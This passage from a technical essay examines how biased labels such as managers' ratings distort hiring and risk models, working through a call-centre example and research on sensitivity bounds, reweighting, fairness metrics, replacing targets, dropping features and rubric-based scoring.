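Requiring equal selection rates can also penalise the group with more good applicants. Suppose 600 of 1,000 female applicants and 400 of 1,000 male applicants would do the job well, and there are 1,000 vacancies. A perfect model would hire all the good applicants, but its impact ratio for men would be 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. Exact parity would require 500 hires from each group, so 100 good women would lose their places to men who would not do the job well. The employer could meet the four-fifths rule by hiring 555 women and 445 men, in which case 45 good women would lose out.

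Yeom and Tschantz give the example of physical strength tests, where equal selection rates for men and women could make a model useless. They also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by throwing out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores.

The usual reply is that an employer whose only evidence is ratings that may be biased can't tell whether the men are less qualified or their managers marked them down. That is fair for jobs without other records, but the employer doesn't know that the groups are equally qualified either. Where a trustworthy test exists, as it may for lifting heavy loads, the case for ignoring it is weak.

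### The biased ranking within each group

Equalising selection rates leaves the model unchanged, so it still ranks the people within each group by their predicted ratings. Whether that matters depends on which people the managers marked down.

In the earlier example with strong and middling candidates, managers marked down 30% of the good women at random. With 1,000 vacancies, the model hired all the men and no women, and the company got 700 good workers. If the company has to hire 500 from each group, it takes the highest scorers in each, who are the strong candidates, and gets 800 good workers. Requiring equal selection rates completely undoes the harm without anyone having to measure the managers' bias.

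In the other version of the example, half the women had taken a career break, and managers marked down 60% of the women who had taken one and did the job well. The model therefore scores strong women with a break at 0.32 and middling women without one at 0.60. If it must hire 500 women, it takes the 500 who never took a break, and 350 of them do the job well. Hiring the 500 strong women instead would have produced 400 who do. The model passes over 250 strong women with a break in favor of 250 middling women without one, but the impact ratio between men and women is still exactly 1.

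The call centre's model scored rugby players above netball players because managers overrated men. If the company hires more women, the first to benefit will be those who list rugby as a hobby, because their application forms resemble men's.

The pymetrics method has the same limitation. US law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, so pymetrics did not set separate thresholds for each group. According to Wilson and colleagues, it searched for a set of game features that predicted well and passed the four-fifths test. This may remove the features that most clearly separate the groups, but the model still ranks everyone by how closely they resemble the employees the client considered its best.

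Selection rates also describe groups, so they can look acceptable while the same individuals fail everywhere they apply. Of the 522 people in the pymetrics data who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is only about 20 people. But at every number of applications, more people failed everywhere than would have if the decisions had been independent.

An auditor could detect the career-break problem without ratings by comparing selection rates for women who took a break and women who did not, since the model hires none of the first group and all of the second. But the auditor would have to think of making that comparison, because Local Law 144 requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor also could not tell from selection rates whether people who took a break do the job less well.

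## The view that the error in the ratings can be modelled and corrected

An auditor who doesn't trust the ratings but doesn't want to leave them out can assume a certain amount of error and calculate what follows. The most cautious version is sensitivity analysis, which means calculating how much marking down it would take to overturn a finding. Other methods go further and use the assumption to correct for that error when training a model.

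### How much marking down would overturn a finding

Researchers who study causes often worry about a factor they didn't measure, so they report how strong it would have to be to explain away their result. Fogliato and colleagues applied the same idea to fairness audits. In the simplest version, managers never overrate anyone and the men's labels are all correct. Let α be the share of all women who do the job well but have a bad rating. The auditor chooses a value for α without knowing which of these women the model selected. At one extreme it selected none of them, and at the other it selected all of them. If N is the number of women, then

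TP / (TP + FP) ≤ true predictive value ≤ (TP + αN) / (TP + FP)

In the workforce of strong and middling candidates, managers marked down 210 of the 1,000 women, so α is 21%. The model selected 500 women, and 280 of them had good ratings. Their true predictive value must therefore be between 56% (280 of 500) and 98% (490 of 500). Similar bounds exist for the other metrics:

| | Men | Women, on ratings | Women, possible range | Women, in truth |
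|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 70% | 56% | 56% to 98% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 57% | 40% to 70% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 43% | 3% to 73% | 33% |

The auditor can also calculate how much bias in the ratings would overturn the finding. Measured against the ratings, the predictive value for women is 14 points lower than for men. The gap would close if 70 more of the 500 selected women were good workers. Managers would therefore need to have marked down only 7% of all women, provided that the model selected every woman they marked down. If they marked women down at random, the model would have rejected some of those women, and the figure would be about 12%.

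The gap in true positive rates is much more robust. The model rejected 210 women with good ratings. Even if all 500 women it selected were good, it would have found only 500 of 710 good women, or 70%, compared with 100% of the good men. No amount of marking down can explain this gap, so an auditor who is sure that managers didn't overrate women can report it with confidence.

### COMPAS and the Pennsylvania sentencing data

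Fogliato and colleagues developed the method for criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The tool's defenders replied that it satisfied predictive parity and was calibrated by group. Both sides used new arrests as the measure of reoffending. But if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same offence, a larger share of white reoffenders will be missing from the arrest records.

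Fogliato and colleagues treated the records of Black defendants as accurate and assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. If these hidden reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, both groups would have reoffended at the same rate. Even then, the disparities in error rates grew for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores.

The finding that COMPAS was calibrated is fragile. One test of calibration could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and would fail at 7% whatever their scores. Another test would fail with 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10.

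The researchers also built their own risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records and tested it on 55,031 people. When arrests were used to measure reoffending, the score overestimated the risk of white offenders. This could be explained if just 3% of white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. In the second test, the score could be calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

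The bounds can be too wide to be of much use. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. If 12% of them were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues accept that the extreme cases seem unlikely, but the recorded data generally can't rule them out. To narrow the range, an auditor has to make assumptions about which people are mislabelled.

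### Reweighting the ratings

A developer who wants to correct the model must also make an assumption of this kind. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness metric. At the call centre, this could mean that equal shares of men and women do the job well. Jiang and Nachum also assume that the ratings are as close to the true labels as a given amount of bias allows, which might hold if managers tried to be accurate but had an unconscious prejudice.

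It follows from these assumptions that the bias multiplies every woman's odds of a good rating by the same number. (Odds are the chance of a good rating divided by the chance of a bad one.) The developer can reverse this by giving more weight in training to women's good ratings than to their bad ones. Nobody knows the right weight in advance, so the procedure searches for it:

1. Train a model on the ratings, with every worker counting equally.
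2. Compare the average score for women with the average for everyone.
3. If the women's average is lower, increase a number λ, which starts at zero, in proportion to the gap.
4. Give each woman with a good rating the weight e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and each woman with a bad rating the weight 1 / (1 + e^λ). Men keep equal weights.
5. Train the model again, and repeat until the averages match.

In the strong and middling example, this process stops when a woman's good rating counts about 2.47 times as much as a bad one. The score for strong women rises from 0.56 to 0.76, compared with a true chance of 0.80, and the score for middling women rises from 0.42 to 0.64, compared with a true chance of 0.60. The correction is approximate because marking women down at random reduces their chance of a good rating by a fixed proportion, whereas the method assumes a fixed change in the odds. But it is close enough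 that the model now selects everyone, which is the best decision.

Jiang and Nachum prove that, if their assumptions hold and the weights are right, training on the weighted ratings is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count more than others. They also see a legal advantage in not changing the labels, because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

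Their clearest test used a standard collection of handwritten digits. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". An ordinary model trained on these labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly, the reweighted model 96.2%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.9%. However, they had set the procedure to aim for 10% of answers being "2", which is the correct share, and an employer doesn't know the correct share of women who do the job well.

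Their results on real data are harder to interpret. In predicting high crime in US communities, reweighting for equal selection rates almost eliminated the gap but raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. Both error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, so some of the apparent errors could be corrections if the labels were biased. If the labels were accurate, the method made the model much worse.

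A single weight for all women also can't correct errors that affect only some of them. Suppose again that managers mark down only women who took a career break. The procedure then gives a weight of about 2.95. The score for strong women with a break rises to 0.58, so the model selects them. Middling women with a break score 0.48, so the model rejects them, although 60% of them do the job well. Middling women without a break score 0.82 and would still get a scarce vacancy ahead of strong women with a break.

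### Equal opportunity as a correction

Another approach is to train on the ratings as they are, but consider only models that satisfy a fairness metric. Equal opportunity led the call centre to the right choice in this way, and the theorem that Blum and Stangl proved gives the exact conditions for it to work. Let r be the share of women in the data, η the share of people whom the best possible model gets wrong, and v the share of good women whom managers mark down at random. If men and women are equally qualified and equally predictable, and the labels are the only thing wrong with the data, the conditions reduce to

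1 − 2η > 2rv(1 − η)

If women are half the workforce and the best model is wrong about 20% of people, training with equal opportunity will find that model as long as managers mark down fewer than 75% of the good women. Without the requirement, training would produce a model that rejects every woman once that share passed 37.5%. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects all the women must also reject all the men, which adds many errors because the men's ratings are accurate. Above 75%, rejecting everyone still gives fewer errors against the ratings than the best model does, so training produces a model that rejects everyone.

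Equalized odds fails under the same conditions, as it did for the accurate model. Blum and Stangl also reject selection rate parity, but their example depends on people being absent from the data. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women do the job well, but 250 of those 500 women are missing from the company's records. Of the 750 women who remain, 250 do the job well. A perfect model would select 33% of these women and 50% of the men, which violates selection rate parity. To match the men's rate, the company would also have to select 125 women who do the job badly.

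If everyone is on record and only the labels are wrong, a perfect model selects half of each group and satisfies selection rate parity. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limitations in this case, but their example doesn't show it. In the strong and middling workforce, requiring equal selection rates leads to selecting everybody, as equal opportunity does.

Reweighting can also fail when people are missing from the data. Suppose a quarter of the men and a quarter of 1,000 women do the job well, and the company has already dismissed two-thirds of the women who do it badly. That leaves 250 women who do the job well and 250 who do it badly. Managers give bad ratings to half of the women who do it well, so 125 of the 500 have good ratings. This is 25%, the same as for the men, so a method that compares the two shares would make no correction. If managers marked down slightly more of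 the women who do the job well, the model would reject every woman. Blum and Stangl show that requiring equal opportunity still produces the best model in such cases, as long as the men's data are plentiful and accurate enough.

### Equal opportunity or equal selection rates

Liao and Naghizadeh are more favourable to selection rate parity, because it is robust even when managers overrate men at random. In their experiments on census records, they first mislabelled some high-earning women as low earners, then some low-earning men as high earners. The gap in true positive rates grew nearly 30 times as fast with the errors about men, even in models trained to satisfy equal opportunity, which requires those rates to be equal. The gap in selection rates hardly changed in either case for models trained to satisfy parity.

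The two papers partly disagree because they consider different errors. Blum and Stangl allow for people missing from the data, Liao and Naghizadeh allow for overrated men, and neither paper allows for both.

| What is wrong with the records | Equal opportunity | Selection rate parity |
|---|---|---|
| Managers mark down good women at random | Still holds on the true labels | Still holds on the true labels |
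| Managers overrate poor male workers at random | Generally fails on the true labels | Still holds on the true labels |
| Good women are missing from the records | Can still find the best model | Can rule out the best model |

They also define success differently. Blum and Stangl look for the most accurate model, whereas Liao and Naghizadeh ask whether a metric satisfied on the biased labels is also satisfied on the true ones. Selection rate parity meets the second standard more easily because it uses no labels, but a model can satisfy parity and still choose badly. Liao and Naghizadeh show that when managers mark down women, a company that requires selection rate parity or equal opportunity sets its thresholds too high for both groups, and so rejects qualified men as well as qualified women. If few women are qualified, slight marking down raises the women's threshold more under selection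 rate parity than under equal opportunity. In their experiment with credit scores, parity also cost the lender more.

An employer choosing between the two metrics therefore needs to know whether its managers overrate men and whether capable women are missing from its records. Neither metric is generally reliable if the application form understates what women can do, for example by including a test that scores every woman 1.5 points too low.

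A cruder correction is to discard the women's ratings and train only on the men's. Blum and Stangl mention that biased labels stop being a concern if the same model is best for both groups. In the call centre example, the men's ratings give scores of 0.80 for strong candidates and 0.60 for middling ones, and these scores are also right for women. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments in which, once 20% of a disadvantaged group's good labels were flipped, leaving the group out of the training data gave better results on equal opportunity. But a model trained only on men cannot learn the value of qualifications that mainly women have, and it learns whatever mistakes managers make about men.

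### Describing how a rating comes about

Instead of adjusting weights, a developer can write down how true performance turns into a rating and include this description in the training. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, do this with a programming language for rules that hold with some probability. Suppose the model gives an applicant a chance s of doing the job well, managers mark down good workers with probability d, and they overrate poor workers with probability u. The chance of a good rating is then

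s(1 − d) + (1 − s)u

The rates d and u can differ between men and women. Training adjusts s until the formula matches the recorded ratings, and the employer then uses s to select applicants. For strong women, 56% of whom have good ratings, setting d to 0.3 and u to 0 gives s = 0.80, the correct value.

In tests on artificial data, a model trained this way performed almost as well as one trained on the true labels when the researchers supplied the correct error rates. Small mistakes in the rates did little harm, but they can matter more near a threshold. If the call centre assumed that managers marked down 15% of good women instead of 30%, middling women would score just over 0.49, and the model would still reject all of them.

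The researchers also used a dataset with real human prejudice, covering 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, the organisers had primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to guess from each student's record whether the student had passed. Adriaensen and colleagues trained their model on the guesses, again assuming that they knew the error rates, and tested it against the real results. It predicted those results better than rival fairness methods did. The rivals appeared better when measured against the biased guesses, so a developer without the exam results would probably have chosen one of them.

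A version that assumed nobody had been overrated did even better. Only 149 of the students had failed, which may have been too few to estimate how often people wrongly guess that a failing student passed. An employer with a few hundred workers would have the same problem if it tried to estimate a separate error rate for each group and each kind of mistake.

Statisticians can also learn about labelling errors from disagreements between raters. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) model three sources of error: difficult items, raters' lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. They applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had each judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, and had reviewed the judgments two months later. All three sources of error were present, and the odds of a wrong label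 were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others.

The call centre would find this hard to copy. Each worker usually has one manager, who gives one rating a year, so a low rating could reflect either the worker or the manager. If several managers rated everyone, the company could see that one of them was harsher towards women than the others. But it could not detect a prejudice that all the managers shared, because Chew and colleagues count disagreement with the consensus as error, and the consensus would contain the prejudice.

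Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers’ Biases*, use a small set of trusted labels instead of relying on a consensus. They train a separate model to imitate each rater, adjust the models so that imperfect imitation distorts the comparison less, and apply them to the people with trusted labels. If one manager's model rates 90% of the good men as good but only 60% of the good women, while another manager's model does so for 90% and 80%, the first manager is probably more biased. The people with trusted labels don't have to be the ones the managers rated, so a company could use a careful assessment from another office.

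In simulations with 400 trusted labels per group, the method ranked raters at least as well as comparing the shares of men and women each rater approved. But Dong and colleagues aim only to rank raters. Knowing which manager is fairest doesn't give the company that manager's error rate, which it needs to correct the ratings.

### Detecting biased labels without clean ones

Two papers from 2026 look for biased labels using only the training data. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) estimate how strongly each training example affects a model's predictions, on the theory that a wrong label affects the model in an unusual way. They changed 20% of the labels for one class of handwritten digits, and the method found nearly 90% of the changed labels. When they did the same with chest X-rays, the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence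 scores.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique called confident learning to find images where people have drawn an outline too wide or too narrow. A model predicts each label after training on other examples. The method counts a label as a suspected error if the model gives a different class a probability at least as high as its average for examples labelled with that class. The paper then compares the rates of suspected errors between groups.

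Both techniques work best when the right answer is visible in the data, as it is in a clear picture of a 7. An application form doesn't show whether someone does the job well. Of the 500 women with strong applications at the call centre, 220 have bad ratings. Managers marked 120 of them down unfairly and the other 100 do the job badly, but all 220 look the same on the form.

Confident learning could even flag the wrong ratings. Suppose the call centre's model has learned the managers' bias and gives strong men 0.80, middling men 0.60, strong women 0.56 and middling women 0.42. The rule above then confidently classes strong men as good and middling women as not good, so the method flags the 100 strong men with bad ratings and the 210 middling women with good ratings. All 310 of these ratings are correct, and none of the 210 marked-down women is flagged. From these flags, an auditor would conclude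 that managers had been too generous to women.

If the model couldn't detect gender, the method would do better, flagging the bad ratings of 220 strong women and only 100 strong men. But it would flag exactly the same people if every rating were accurate and the women really had done worse. When nobody has verified the labels, Parikh and colleagues describe their results as proxy estimates, because the model's mistakes may look like labelling errors. Their method for correcting the bias also requires knowing which group has the cleaner labels. They can choose the group that the model learns more easily, but they acknowledge that its examples may simply be easier.

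### What the ratings can't confirm

All the corrections depend on an assumption about the form of the error, and usually about its size. Fitting the ratings well doesn't show that the assumption is right. In the strong and middling example, suppose the developer believes that managers mark down good women at random but doesn't know how often:

| Assumed share of good women marked down | Strong women who are really good | Middling women who are really good | Middling women selected? |
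|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 42% | No |
| 10% | 62% | 47% | No |
| 30% | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| 44% | 100% | 75% | Yes |

Every row predicts the same ratings, with 56% of strong women and 42% of middling women rated good, so more ratings from the same managers would not help the developer choose between the rows. For this reason, Adriaensen and colleagues rule out learning the error rates and the model together.

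A common solution is to assume that men and women are equally likely to do the job well. Since 70% of the men have good ratings and only 49% of the women do, managers must then have marked down 30% of the good women. Blum and Stangl's reweighting uses this assumption, and so does Jiang and Nachum's method when its goal is equal selection rates. An auditor needs the same assumption to treat unequal selection rates as a fault. Under this assumption, applying a single weight to all women helps little, because it normally moves them up relative to men without changing the ranking among them. The company could get a similar result without the weights by selecting more of the highest-scoring women.

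The data can sometimes prove an assumption wrong. In the career-break version, 80% of strong women without a break have good ratings. If managers had marked down 30% of all good women at random, the true share of good performers in that group would be 80% divided by 0.7, or 114%, which is impossible. A developer who noticed this would know that the errors weren't spread evenly, but still couldn't tell from the ratings whether managers were unfair to women who took a break or whether those women did the job less well.

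Answering that question requires evidence from outside the ratings. Some researchers estimate error rates from field experiments, and an employer can have independent assessors examine the work of a small sample. In the original example, 210 of the 510 women with bad ratings (41%) do the job well. If the company reassessed a random 100 of the 510, its estimate of the share of good women whom managers marked down would typically fall between 25% and 35% because of sampling error. Any rate in that range leads to the right decision about middling women.

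The sample should also be large enough to compare different groups of women. The overall figure would be 41% in the career-break version too, so a developer who looked only at that figure might apply the wrong correction. If the company reassessed 50 women with a career break and 50 without, it would find that about 58% of the first group deserved a good rating and none of the second group did. If the assessors share the managers' prejudice, they will confirm some of the unfair ratings and the company will correct too little.

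## The view that the target should be replaced

A correction for prejudice helps only if the corrected rating would measure the right thing. If the call centre's managers reward speed instead of resolved complaints, a model trained on their ratings will still favour people who handle calls quickly, even after the developer has equalised selection rates or reweighted the labels. People who hold this view would rather put the effort into a better measure of performance. They can add that a developer needs some trustworthy assessments anyway, to find out how often managers mark people down. A company that can collect enough of these assessments could train the model on them instead of the ratings.

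### From health costs to health needs

The best-known example of replacing a target comes from medicine. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing care and more appointments, and they use commercial models to decide whom to enrol. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the designers of one such model used past health care spending as a proxy for medical need, which was a common choice.

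Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared patients to whom the model gave the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker than the white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The model predicted costs, and because of unequal access to care, less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Someone who is ill but rarely sees a doctor costs little, so an accurate cost forecast gives that person a low score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked the model only against actual costs could easily have missed the problem, because cost looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of accuracy.

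*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two 2021 papers as evidence that training on the outcome of interest, where feasible, reduces racial inequality and makes predictions more accurate. One of the two, by Pierson and colleagues, is about unexplained differences in pain.

Hospitals have an advantage over employers here because their records contain fairly direct evidence of illness, such as how many chronic diseases a patient has. Researchers could compare the costs with that evidence. The call centre has no such record of who is good at the job, so it has to start by working out what its ratings measure.

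### Checking what a rating measures

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a set of checks from the social sciences, where researchers often study things that nobody can observe directly, such as social class or a teacher's effectiveness. Any measure of such things depends on assumptions, which the checks test. Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether the result is right. They describe one kind of reliability and seven aspects of validity, and they treat validity as a matter of degree. They apply them to health costs, arrest records and teachers' scores, but the checks suit a manager's rating equally well.

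| Check | Question | What the call centre should find |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the thing measured has not changed? | A worker whose work is steady gets similar ratings in January and June |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Colleagues recognise the people rated 5 as good at the job |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Ratings reflect help given to colleagues and ignore accents |
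| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures already known to be sound? | Ratings agree with scores that outside assessors give to recorded calls |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Ratings are no more closely related to gender than performance is |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Highly rated workers have fewer customers who ring back with the same problem |
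| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the subject? | Ratings rise after training that is known to work |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Using ratings to hire does not shut out capable people |

Several of these checks are poor at finding prejudice. Prejudice that stays the same every year can even improve reliability, because it makes the ratings more repeatable. Suppose half the variation in ratings among men, and half among women, comes from lasting differences in performance and the rest from luck. Two years' ratings of the same workers will then correlate at 0.5. If managers start rating every woman one point lower than an equally good man every year, on a scale where the variance within each group is 1, the correlation across an evenly mixed workforce rises to 0.6.

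Agreement between measures can mislead in a similar way. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, whose scores would probably correlate with those of any other tool that treats arrests as crimes. Likewise, a second manager's rating may not be independent of the first if both work in the same office. A difference in ratings between men and women is also weak evidence of bias, because checking discriminant validity requires some idea of how large the real difference in performance is.

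The most useful check for the call centre is probably the comparison that exposed the problem with the health model. The company compares men and women with the same rating on something the managers didn't judge, such as how often customers ring back with the same problem. In the example where managers marked down 150 of the 500 good women, 150 of the 650 women rated not good do the job well, but none of the 500 men with that rating do. If good workers get fewer repeat calls, the women rated not good will average fewer than the men with that rating. The company needs a record of repeat calls that managers can't influence, and an obvious alternative is to train the model on such records instead of the ratings.

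### Replacing ratings with counts

Many US school districts have scored teachers by how much their pupils' test results change, and Jacobs and Wallach use these scores to illustrate several failures. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The evidence against Sarah Wysocki's low score was the opinion of her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents, who all thought highly of her. One widely used system, EVAAS, consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more pupils who were non-white, poor or learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these lower scores reflect inequalities outside the teachers' control than that better teachers avoid those schools.

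Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, found that a manager's bias can change how well people work. The bias can therefore affect even performance records that seem close to perfect, such as those from a supermarket till that times every item a cashier scans.

The researchers studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. Senior cashiers could ask for particular shifts, but a computer program set the new cashiers' hours, so chance largely determined which manager each worked under on a given day. The researchers classed 28% of the cashiers as minority workers because they had North African or sub-Saharan African names. To measure bias, they gave the managers an implicit association test, in which a manager sorts names and adjectives as fast as possible. The test measures whether the manager sorts faster when North African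 names share a side of the screen with words like "incompetent" than when French names do. About two-thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe bias.

The researchers then compared each cashier's work on days with more and less biased managers, using the equation

output = cashier's own level + β₂ × bias + β₁ × (minority × bias) + error

Here "minority" is 1 for a minority cashier and 0 for anyone else. A biased manager might be a bad manager whose whole staff works less well, and β₂ captures that effect. The coefficient of interest is β₁, the additional change for minority cashiers when the manager is one standard deviation more biased.

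| Record | Average for all cashiers | Additional change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Days absent | 1.6% | 1.0 percentage point more |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule | about 0 | 3.3 fewer |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | 1.2 more |

The effect on absence is large compared with the average, while the effect on scanning speed is only about 1.5%. The true effects may be larger, because the test is a noisy measure of bias. Scores from people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.56, and Glover and colleagues estimate that this noise shrinks the measured effects by a factor of about 1.8.

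The biased managers don't seem to have been hostile. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks. Biased managers also assigned them less cleaning, which was cashiers' least favorite job. The best explanation is that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who were also slightly less likely to remember them afterwards. Cashiers of all backgrounds scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they later remembered.

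Across all days in the study, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. The researchers estimate that majority cashiers served 162 customers a day and minority cashiers served 2.8 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On days with unbiased managers, however, minority cashiers served about 14 (9%) more customers than majority cashiers.

A developer who looked only at the averages would find no gap between the groups and might reasonably conclude that these labels were fair. The tills recorded the work correctly, but minority cashiers would perform differently under other managers. A model trained on the records would predict how well minority applicants do under the chain's current managers. If it could detect their background, it would rank them below majority applicants who would do no better under fair managers. Even if the forecast were accurate, the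 employer would be penalizing applicants for its own managers' conduct. This also weakens the argument that ratings must be fair if output shows the same gap, since the same managers may have caused both.

The chain could train only on days with unbiased managers, but it would have to know which managers were unbiased, and those days made up 11% of the data (482 of 4,371 working days). Choosing carefully which record to use as the target helps somewhat. Minutes worked is a poor measure of effort because managers decide whom to ask to stay late. Payment time, from the last item to the end of the sale, did not change with the manager's bias, but it depends mostly on how fast the customer pays.

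The comparison of the same cashiers under different managers is strong evidence that the effect exists, though it comes from one chain. The managers took the test an average of 17 months after the recorded shifts, and Glover and colleagues can't fully rule out that bad experiences with minority workers had shaped some managers' attitudes. The 9% figure is less certain, because it comes from only 301 working days and assumes that an average customer buys 25 items.

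As a compromise between a rating and a count, a call centre could have trained assessors score a random sample of each worker's calls, with names removed and voices disguised. The assessors would judge quality that a count misses, and knowing less about the worker would limit their prejudice. But a worker would still score lower if she handled calls badly because her manager's neglect had discouraged her.

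### Dropping features that carry the bias

If a company can't get a better target, it can change what the model knows about applicants. Developers usually include every available fact, on the theory that useful facts improve predictions and useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can fail when the labels are biased. Take a feature Z and call all the other features X. The developer should drop Z if, among people with the same X, it is related in opposite directions to the label and to true performance:

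Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. When the model's score changes linearly with Z, the rule guarantees that dropping Z will not increase the average squared error against true performance.

The same factor can be related to the true outcome and the recorded one with opposite signs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Something similar could happen if the call centre used a model to choose team leaders. Two women both received a 3 last year, one of them from a manager who rates women harshly. She is probably the better worker, since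 a 3 from him is harder to get. But if she stays on his team, her next rating will probably be lower than the other woman's, so a model trained on ratings will count having him as a manager against her.

The career-break example shows how much dropping a feature can achieve. The break was unrelated to how well women worked, so its covariance with true performance is zero. A more general version of the theorem covers this borderline case.

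| Average squared error for women | On the ratings | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the career break | 0.200 | 0.290 |
| Model ignores the career break | 0.245 | 0.245 |

A model that ignores the break predicts ratings less accurately but performance more accurately. It also puts strong women with a break (0.56) back ahead of middling women without one (0.42). But women's scores remain too low compared with men's unless the developer can also remove everything that reveals gender.

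A developer can calculate only one of the two covariances, because the other involves Y*. In the career-break example, 32% of strong women with a break have good ratings. That figure would be the same if only 40% of them did the job well and managers had marked down a fifth of those. The break would then be useful information, and dropping it would make the predictions worse. If the error in the ratings is random noise, using more features never makes them worse.

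Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem in their first case study, of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Nobody knows which of those arrested offended again without being caught, so the researchers simulated the offences under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same record, but it did harm if they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

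Their second case study includes a real measure of the outcome. They used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, a synthetic copy that preserves the statistical patterns in the patients' records, to train two models to predict future costs. One model used all 150 facts about each patient. The other used 128 facts about current health and left out past costs, race, sex and age. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. Choosing inputs that concern the outcome of interest can therefore improve a model even when its target is wrong.

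An employer with far too few careful assessments to train a model could still use them to choose which features to drop. In the original example of strong and middling candidates, letting the model detect gender changes its decisions only for the 500 middling women, whom it then rejects. If assessors examined 100 of these women, they would expect to find about 60 who do the job well. They would be very unlikely to find fewer than 50, which would lead the employer to choose the wrong model.

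### Scoring applicants against a rubric

Deciding which features to drop is hopeless when the inputs are 1,000 numbers from a text embedding, none of which has a clear meaning. Isley and colleagues therefore start with an empty list and add only what experts consider relevant. For the public policy programme whose applications they studied, they worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures:

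- 335 concern academic record, such as grades in particular courses.
- 39 concern letters of recommendation, such as how strongly the writer endorses the applicant.
- 14 concern the essays.
- 8 concern work history.

Language models then scored every application on each measure, producing a list of numbers that the researchers call a rubric embedding. A simple model learned how much weight to give each measure by training on the deliberately biased admissions scores.

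The rubric models showed almost no bias in the correspondence test, because changing an applicant's apparent gender hardly changes measures such as a calculus grade. At every level of added bias, they also admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. Adding the text embeddings to the rubric worsened predictions of the true scores.

A popular alternative, which averages the scores of the male and female versions of each application, did worse. Averaging guarantees a perfect result on the correspondence test. But the original model had favoured the female versions even without biased labels, apparently because it lacked some academic information. Averaging removed this advantage without adding the missing information, so it penalised qualified women.

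The experiment suited the rubric unusually well, because the "true" scores came from admissions officers who judged applications on much the same criteria they had helped put in the rubric. Isley and colleagues explain the result by saying that once a model has the rubric measures, the rest of the text adds almost no information about the score. A call centre, by contrast, wants to predict how people will work after it hires them, and its experts may not know which parts of an application matter for that. If its rubric left out something important, the predictions would be less accurate, and the company might not notice.

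A rubric also can't stop biased labels from distorting the weights. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service: if more women than men have done it, labels biased against women will make it seem less valuable than it is. At the call centre, a rubric might include years of continuous experience. If managers mark down women who took a career break, the model will give continuous experience too much weight, even though every item in the rubric is relevant to the job. In the admissions experiment, the share of women admitted stayed stable even under heavy bias, but the researchers had lowered women's scores regardless of their other characteristics, and prejudice against mothers or part-time workers would be a harder test.

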